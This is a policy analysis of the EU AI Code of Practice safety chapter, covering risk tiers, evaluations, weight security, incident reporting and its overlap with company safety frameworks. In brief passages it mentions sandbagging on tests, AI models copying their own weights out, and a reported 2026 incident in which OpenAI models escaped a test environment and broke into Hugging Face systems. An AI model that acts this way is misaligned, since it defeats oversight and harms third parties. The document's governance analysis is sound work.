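# The safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice as a model for risk management outside Europe

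## What the safety chapter is and what it would mean to export it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help AI developers comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose AI models. The third, Safety and Security (the safety chapter), applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models and contains ten commitments on assessing, limiting and reporting severe risks.

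The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever product it is used in. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Some of these models are classed as having systemic risk. *Article 55*, part of an annotated copy of the law that the non-profit Future of Life Institute keeps online, defines this as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold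 rises as those models improve.

Nobody can measure such a property directly, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold and change the threshold.

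Article 55 places four duties on the providers of these models, the Act's term for the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The Act contains little else on the matter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that a duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves a company unsure what to do in practice.

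EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as operational rules from European standardisation bodies. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears, so the Code is meant to be temporary. Its safety chapter turns four short duties into a procedure.

### Who wrote the chapter, and when

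The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts to lead the drafting of the Code. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the field. Nine of them led the work on safety, as chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups. They were Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, Markus Anderljung, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel, Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake, Alexander Zacherl and Marta Ziosi. Although the chapter's legal force comes from the EU, a good part of the expertise behind it came from elsewhere. Rajkumar had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and Zacherl had joined it early, while Reuel and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, were both at Stanford.

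Work began with a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions, and an online plenary on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The second followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 people from industry, academia, civil society and national governments took part, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

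Model providers had privileged access to this process, meeting the chairs in separate workshops during the drafting rounds as well as attending the plenary with everyone else. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil-society groups accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving American technology companies too much influence, while others found the pace and the technical demands a barrier to taking part. The providers' role makes the chapter's influence harder to trace, because a company whose policies resemble the chapter may have borrowed from it or may have contributed to its wording. The AI Office also invited public bodies from around the world as observers, and the Act required it to take account of "international approaches", so ideas could pass in both directions between Europe and the rest of the world from the start.

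The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, one day after the Commission issued a formal opinion that the Code was adequate (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

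### What a company gains by signing

A provider signs by sending the AI Office a form. In return, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus its enforcement on whether the provider follows the Code, and to trust it more than it otherwise would. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith. A provider can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefit of signing for those it omits. It can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and each signatory then decides whether to sign the new version.

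Under Article 55 of the AI Act, following a code of practice can help a company "demonstrate compliance", but only harmonised standards bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take a company that follows them to have obeyed the law. Commentators often write, wrongly, that signing the Code also brings this presumption. CSET did so and called it a strong incentive to sign. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge distinguished the two correctly in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), within weeks of the Code's publication. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In practice the difference is probably smaller than in law, since the Commission has endorsed the Code and supervises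 signatories against it. Still, the Commission could find a company in breach of the Act even if it followed the chapter fully.

The chapter also serves as a benchmark for companies that refuse to sign it. They have to show by other means that they meet the same four duties, and the European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

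### The claim that the chapter could become a global standard

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* opens with a statement that the nine chairs and vice-chairs issued on the day of publication. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and wrote that it "can be a starting point for global standards" for developing and deploying frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. They were judging their own work, and the second claim is fairly modest, since a starting point is something that others will revise.

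In the same statement, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the duties, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or find better criteria. A year later, the threshold in the Act had not changed. Anyone who copies the chapter abroad has to decide whether a procedure meant for a handful of very large developers suits the companies in their own country.

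Others voiced similar hopes that summer, but they were hoping for different things. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, expected the Code to have a global impact because other countries often emulate EU rules, but conceded that how far this would happen in AI was "hotly debated". It most wanted others to learn from the drafting process, as a playbook for making decisions about AI democratically. A foreign government could adopt that process and end up with quite different rules.

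Siméon Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk subtitled "Towards a Global Standard for Frontier AI Risk Management", focused more on what companies do. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates developers' safety policies and advises companies and governments on them. Campos expected the chapter to raise the standard of the best companies more than that of the worst, which would do as little as they could get away with. The EU would struggle to stop them unless other major countries began to enforce something similar. But Campos also expected that methods developed to satisfy the chapter would remain available for others to adopt, even if European enforcement later weakened. Campos reported that company representatives gave the Code far higher priority than any voluntary pledge, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This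 testimony is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the Code, but one who deals with these companies directly.

### Three kinds of export

"Exporting" the chapter can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

One is legal reach. The AI Act covers companies established outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, which under the European Commission's guidance includes offering it through an online interface, downloads, cloud services and even some internal uses. Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative inside the EU before selling there. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the amendments of July 2026. An American company that follows the chapter for the models it sells in Europe is obeying the law of a place where it does business, whether or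 not anyone outside Europe finds the chapter persuasive.

The European procedure spreads beyond its legal reach when a company applies it everywhere, including in countries that do not require it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect", and lawyers call this market-driven form *de facto*. It depends on the EU being too valuable a market to leave, and on the cost of making one version of a product for Europe and another for everyone else. CSET saw grounds to expect the effect here, because training a model above the threshold is so expensive that a company is unlikely to build a second one for countries where the Act does not apply.

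That argument is sound for whatever is built into the model, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. It is considerably weaker for the rest of the chapter, much of which concerns documents, internal responsibilities and reports to a regulator. A company can send a detailed risk report to the AI Office and give nothing comparable to any other government. It can also release a product later in Europe than elsewhere, or never release it there. CSET also pointed out that because the Code is voluntary, firms may devise their own ways of meeting the Act, in which case the Act could shape practice worldwide without the chapter doing so. A change in the general policy that governs a company's models in every country would be good evidence of the market form, and much stronger evidence than an annex written for European readers.

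The remaining kind of export is copying by legislatures, standards bodies, industry groups or companies with no European sales. Copying by governments is the legal, or *de jure*, form of the Brussels effect. In Bradford's account, the market form often leads to the legal one, because firms that already pay to comply with EU rules have a reason to want the same rules imposed on their competitors at home. Governments may also copy because a finished text saves them work. The chairs' phrase about global standards refers most naturally to copying, which is also the hardest kind of export to prove because laws and policies on AI risk draw on the same few ideas and experts.

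### Four tests of influence

Resemblance alone settles little, then. Four tests help to separate borrowing from common ancestry and coincidence.

Date order comes first because it can rule out influence, although a later date shows only that influence was possible. A document written before 14 November 2024 cannot have drawn on the published drafts, and one written before 10 July 2025 cannot have drawn on the final text. Between those dates, influence could have run either way. A policy from February 2025 might reflect the second draft, or the people who wrote it might have commented on that draft.

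Markers are features specific enough to the chapter that finding them elsewhere suggests borrowing. One candidate is the requirement that a company estimate when it will first have a model that ranks higher on its own scale of risk levels than any it has built so far. Distinctive wording, or an unusual combination of items in the same order, would also count. A promise to test for dangerous capabilities would not, because several companies had made one before the drafters started. Since a feature cannot serve as a marker if an older document contains it, each candidate needs to be checked against what companies and governments had published by late 2024.

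Documents may also provide evidence of influence. A company may write that it changed its policy to comply with the Code, a bill's sponsor may cite the chapter, or records may show that the people who drafted one text worked on the other. Such evidence is stronger than resemblance, but motives affect what people put on record. A company under European supervision has reason to present its existing habits as compliance. An American legislator may have reason not to mention the EU, because Chatham House describes the administration as a staunch opponent of the EU's approach. And because providers, foreign officials and academics all took part in the drafting, proof of contact does not show whether an idea came from the Code or was brought to it.

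The last test is what would probably have happened without the chapter, and it requires more judgement than the others. Developers had promised at Seoul to publish safety policies, and some had done so even before then. Competition, customer pressure and domestic laws might have produced much the same documents without any European text. The most useful comparisons are between companies that signed and companies that did not, or between a single company's policies before and after July 2025. If signatories and non-signatories changed in the same way at the same time, a common cause is a more likely explanation than the chapter. If only the signatories changed, and on the points where the chapter goes beyond earlier practice, the case for influence is much stronger, though companies that chose to sign may already have been more inclined to make those changes.

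## The risk-management procedure the chapter lays down

The chapter's ten commitments describe a cycle. A company writes down how it will judge severe risks, applies that method to each model, adds safeguards until it considers the risks acceptable, and reports the results to the AI Office. Numbered measures spell out each commitment, and four appendices cover the risks, an exemption for weaker models, testing and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. What the commitments require depends largely on how one reads "appropriate" and "state of the art". The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond the best practice that providers accept.

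### The safety framework

Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a safety framework that covers all its models and describes how it assesses and limits risks. The framework also sets trigger points for quick tests during development, for example when training has used a certain amount of computation or when a new group of users gets access. It states the company's criteria for accepting a risk, including its risk tiers, and outlines the safeguards for each tier. If outsiders such as governments have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the framework must explain how.

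For each risk that has tiers, the company must also include in its framework a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes with other providers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts give the company and the AI Office some warning of the safeguards they will need next.

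The people with authority inside a company must approve its framework within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. After release, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it. It checks whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next year and whether it has followed the framework, including any breaches and the reasons for them. For every new version, the company must record what changed and why in a changelog.

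### Identifying and analysing the risks

Commitment 2 starts from the five broad types of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The company draws up a list of what its model might cause under these headings. The examples in Appendix 1 range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and harm to animals. The company then keeps the risks that meet the rest of the Act's definition. It has no such discretion over four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess:

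- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to design or obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

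The company writes scenarios for how each risk on its list could lead to harm. Commitment 3 then requires it to analyse each risk, beginning with evidence that is not specific to the model, such as research literature, incident databases and expert interviews.

The next step is to test the model itself, following the standards in Appendix 3. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools that a likely attacker would have. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately performs badly. They need enough computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, which leaves room for shorter tests.

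Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. The company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then count their absence as an added uncertainty when it judges the risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reads the chapter as calling for outside evaluation of each new frontier model, and of a company's most capable models at least every six months afterwards.

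Test scores measure what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause. The chapter therefore also requires risk modelling, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to a disaster, and an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an assessment by Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, calls these two requirements a major advance. Companies at the time typically only compared test scores with capability thresholds. The advance may be smaller in practice, because the chapter lets a company give its estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of figures, as long as it used state-of-the-art methods to reach it.

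The company continues its analysis after release by monitoring how people use the model and giving some independent researchers free access to it, including to its chain of thought (the written reasoning that some models produce before answering). It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

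### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The rest of the procedure supports the decision in Commitment 4. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The company must base the tiers on the model's capabilities, but it may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

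The company then applies its criteria to each risk, and to all of them together, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model's abilities improve after testing, that the tests underestimate them, or that people get around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment.

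Tiers determine which safeguards a model needs. The company may release even a model in a high tier if it concludes that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Because one tier must always remain unreached, the company has to outline the next set of safeguards before it has a model that needs them.

But the company itself decides where the tiers lie and how much risk it will accept, and the chapter gives no figure for either. AI Frontiers contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Papadatos wanted future rules to set explicit limits for AI too, but thought the field was still too young for regulators to define them for every risk. This is a fair defence of the drafters' choice, because aviation has a long record of flights and accidents from which to calculate a limit, and nothing comparable exists for, say,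 AI-assisted biological attacks.

This choice makes supervision harder, however. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies still partly define. Companies decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposed a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

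The company's freedom is somewhat limited because it must justify its criteria in the framework and its decision on each model in the Model Report, and the AI Office receives both. An absurdly high tier would be hard to defend. But the company can revise its tiers later if it explains the change. AI Frontiers rightly describes the tiers as a form of pre-commitment in that the company must set them in advance, but they bind it less firmly than the term suggests.

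### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 covers safeguards in the model and in the service around it. Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, which may include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning (further training that can remove the refusals). The right safeguards depend on how the company distributes the model, because monitoring requests does little good once people can download the model and run it themselves.

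Commitment 6 deals with model theft. A model consists largely of its weights, the numerical values that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The company sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as attackers comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

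A hostile state could spend far more than this. The chapter requires protection against states only where they are among the "other expected threat actors", so two companies could reasonably set quite different security goals. Its category of insider threats is broader than usual because it includes AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company.

Appendix 4 lists the security measures. Among other things, companies should keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights, check at least every six months who has access, and run background checks on staff. They can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download, presumably because stealing it would give an attacker little. The commitment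 also ends once the company publishes the model's weights.

### Reports, responsibilities and records

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report for each model, although closely related models can share one. The report describes the model and explains in detail why the company considers its risks acceptable, including the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It contains the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. It also covers the safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

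The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can provide the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must supply an interim version that includes its reasons for releasing the model. The company then updates the report whenever something seriously weakens those reasons, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

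A company does not have to bring in outside evaluators, publish a summary or update the Model Report every six months for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the full procedure, and the company must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. The exemption will rarely help with a company's most advanced model, which will normally outscore any possible reference.

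Commitment 8 assigns responsibility within the company. It distinguishes four roles:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, for example by a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by the executives who run research or products.
- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** that the process works, by internal audit and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

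A company that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have met the measure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist. The people in these roles also need adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of this would be staff reporting in an anonymous survey that they feel able to raise concerns.

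Under Commitment 10, companies keep documentation on each model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This condition lets companies argue that a summary is unnecessary, so the public may see much less of a company's compliance than the AI Office does. AI Frontiers nevertheless described publication as a firm requirement.

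### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires companies to look for serious incidents involving their models, investigate them and report them. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the chapter also sets a deadline for reporting serious ones.

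A company's first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

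The reporting deadlines are exact, but events in 2026 showed that companies may disagree with others about which incidents trigger them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

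GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identified further gaps. EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. GovAI also wanted mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under the chapter, a near miss can oblige a company to review its framework or update a Model Report, but the company does not have to report it to the AI Office as an incident.

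### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer, has signed the Code and plans to release its first model above the Act's computation threshold on 28 September 2027. The model is better at hacking than its predecessors. Larkfield measures hacking ability with 50 private tasks, each of which involves breaking into a realistic company network. Under its framework, a model is in Tier 1 if it can help a beginner exploit known software flaws, in Tier 2 if it completes half of the tasks unaided, and in Tier 3 if it completes 90%. Larkfield's older models have reached Tier 1.

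Larkfield notifies the Commission on 5 July, so it must confirm its framework by 2 August, which is earlier than the other deadline of 14 September, two weeks before release. It confirms the framework on 2 August and sends the AI Office a copy by 9 August. The framework includes a forecast that Larkfield has a 60% chance of building a Tier 2 model before the end of the year.

Internal and external evaluators test the model for 20 business days, from 9 August to 3 September. The model completes 22 of the 50 tasks, or 44%. This is below the Tier 2 threshold but within Larkfield's safety margin of ten percentage points, so Larkfield treats the model as Tier 2. The existing safeguards were meant for Tier 1, and Larkfield concludes that the risk is not yet acceptable.

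Over the next week Larkfield adds monitoring for requests that look like attacks, restricts the model's strongest hacking abilities to vetted security firms, and tightens protection of the weights. Outside testers try to break the new safeguards from 13 to 24 September, with little success. Larkfield does not have to repeat the parts of the first assessment that are still valid, and on 24 September it judges the risk acceptable. The model goes on sale on 28 September, and Larkfield submits the Model Report to the AI Office by that day. With the AI Office's agreement and an interim report, it could have submitted the full report as late as 19 October.

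Another company with the same model might have set its Tier 2 threshold at 70% of the tasks. Even with the same safety margin, it would have treated the model as Tier 1 and could have released it with the original safeguards. The chapter would permit this if the company could justify the threshold.

On Monday 8 November, Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied the weights. This counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so Larkfield must file a first report by Saturday 13 November, describing what happened, the harm so far, and its response. If it files on that day and the incident is still open, the next report is due by 11 December. If it resolves the incident on 20 December, it has until 18 February 2028 to send a final report with a root-cause analysis. Larkfield also needs to reconsider its Model Report, because its case for release assumed that the company controlled access to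 the model. If Larkfield learned on 1 December that the intruder had used the model to cause serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, it would have until 3 December to report that.

### Markers to look for elsewhere

Several features of the procedure are distinctive enough to be candidate markers.

| Feature | What a match would look like |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | Estimates of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached |
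| Exemption for weaker models | The phrase "similarly safe or safer", or a comparison with a "safe reference model" |
| Risk roles | Oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance |
| List of risks | "Harmful manipulation" alongside the other three specified risks |
| Evaluation samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
| Security baseline | About ten professionals, several months and up to EUR 1 million |
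| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, according to the type of harm |
| Time for evaluators | 20 business days |
| Search for outside evaluators | A public call that stays open for 20 business days |
| Researchers' findings | A limit of 30 business days on delaying publication |

The chapter's numbers are the best evidence that a foreign text drew on it, because they are largely arbitrary. Nothing about AI risk dictates five samples instead of ten, or a budget of EUR 1 million instead of EUR 2 million. A text that contained several of these figures would almost certainly have taken them from the chapter or shared a source with it. The four risk roles are weaker evidence, since the European Commission notes that Commitment 8 reflects practice in other safety-critical industries. Another author could easily arrive at a two-word phrase like "harmful manipulation" independently, but a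 similarly worded list of all four risks would be stronger evidence.

Given their length, Appendices 3 and 4 contain few details that would identify the chapter as a company's source. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which are ordinary terms in research methods. It also suggests qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, but these would suggest borrowing only if another document listed the same alternatives. Most of Appendix 4 is standard cybersecurity, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. The chapter also refers companies to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, so a company with similar controls may have taken them from that report instead.

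Some of the best markers of the chapter's influence will be hard to find in public. The five samples go into a Model Report that only the AI Office needs to see in full, and incident reports go to authorities. The absence of these features from a company's published documents is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't use them. Forecasts, tiers, risk lists and roles belong in the framework, which companies are more likely to publish, so any influence should be easiest to see there.

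### What could move to another country

A company anywhere could adopt much of the chapter without a regulator. It could write a framework, define tiers, forecast when it will reach them, model risks, follow the testing standards in Appendix 3 and secure its weights under Appendix 4. The division of responsibilities should also work outside Europe. The chapter refers to a "management body" with executive and supervisory functions, a term from European company law, but the glossary allows one board to perform both. METR (2025) provides an example framework with a key marking which parts derive from Measure 1.1 or the Act.

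The reporting duties need an authority to receive the reports, though it does not have to be European. A government that copied Commitments 7 and 9 would need staff who can judge a long technical report, a secure way to receive it, and laws that keep its contents confidential, as the AI Act does in Europe. Without such laws, companies would have good reason to leave out the details that make a Model Report useful. The authority would also have to take over small tasks the chapter gives the AI Office, such as deciding whether a company that wants to submit a report late is acting in good faith.

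Other parts depend on EU law. The definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market, the definition of a serious incident comes from the Act, and several deadlines depend on when a company places a model on that market. Another country would have to write its own equivalents. Protection for whistleblowers is also weaker outside Europe. The chapter mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, but METR points out that employees whose contracts fall under EU law also have enforceable rights under a separate directive.

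Another country could copy the decision rule in Commitment 4 word for word, but the rule would work differently there. In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers back the rule, and the AI Office can influence how companies interpret words such as "appropriate". The European Commission explains that the office may issue guidance. The office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to make application of the Code more coherent, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Without a similar body, each company in the other country would decide for itself what the words require, and nobody could overrule its judgement that a risk was acceptable.

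## What the chapter took from company safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy of the kind the safety chapter now requires, almost fourteen months before the Code's drafters released any text. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at Seoul to write similar policies. The chapter cannot be the source of anything it shares with these early documents.

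### The first company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covered only catastrophic risks, which the company defined as devastation on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be of real use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became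 too capable for the safeguards in place.

Anthropic's policy already contained several of the chapter's mechanisms. Anthropic undertook to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, so that there would always be a level it had not reached. The chapter likewise requires a risk tier that has not been reached. Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods. The chapter calls such occasions trigger points. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) suggested testing at "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute", which appears to be borrowed directly from the companies, but the final text gives no figure. Anthropic's tests were also meant to leave a buffer between the first warning and the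 point at which a model became dangerous, much like the chapter's safety margin.

Forecasts, one of the more promising signs that a framework borrowed from the chapter, also have a precedent in company frameworks. Before each training run, Anthropic would estimate internally what the new model would be able to do and how likely it was to reach the next level. These estimates were for executives and the board, and Anthropic stressed that they were not hard commitments. The second draft of the Code went further, calling for estimates of when a company would reach every tier it had not yet reached and for the warning signs it expected along the way. Under the final text, a company must estimate only when it will exceed the highest tier it has already reached. It no longer has to list warning signs, but it must now justify its estimates. Reasoned dates for the next tier in a foreign framework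 would therefore still suggest the Code's influence, but a general promise to forecast capabilities would not.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if no rating was critical.

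These categories correspond closely to the four risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess, with autonomy becoming "loss of control" and persuasion becoming "harmful manipulation". The second draft, from December 2024, included a fifth risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, which was the one most typical of EU law. The final text mentions discrimination only as an example for companies to draw on when they look for further risks. This change brought the list closer to OpenAI's, so a foreign document that covers the same four subjects may not have drawn on the chapter unless its wording also matches. OpenAI, however, removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the chapter made assessing manipulation compulsory.

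Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) defined "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and promised tests that would give warning before a model reached one. The companies' frameworks differ more in terminology than in method. In the talk on global standards, Campos treated "safety and security framework" as the Code's term for what companies called responsible scaling policies or preparedness frameworks.

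Governments and outside researchers had shaped company practice before the Code's drafters turned to it. Anthropic credited the basic idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, and named "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States as another influence. Some of its safeguards for level 2 overlapped with commitments that companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Like Europe, Anthropic hoped that others would take up its approach. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version dated two months before the final Code, that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

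### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first sixteen companies. Most were American, but they also included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK Government had added further names by 7 February 2025. The companies mainly promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France. Each of the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs has a counterpart in the chapter.

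| Seoul paragraph | What the companies promised | Closest part of the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Commitments 2 and 3, which add risk modelling and estimates of probability and severity |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from trusted actors such as home governments | Measure 4.1 on risk tiers, which requires no outside input |
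| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Outline of safeguards for each tier; Commitments 5 and 6 |
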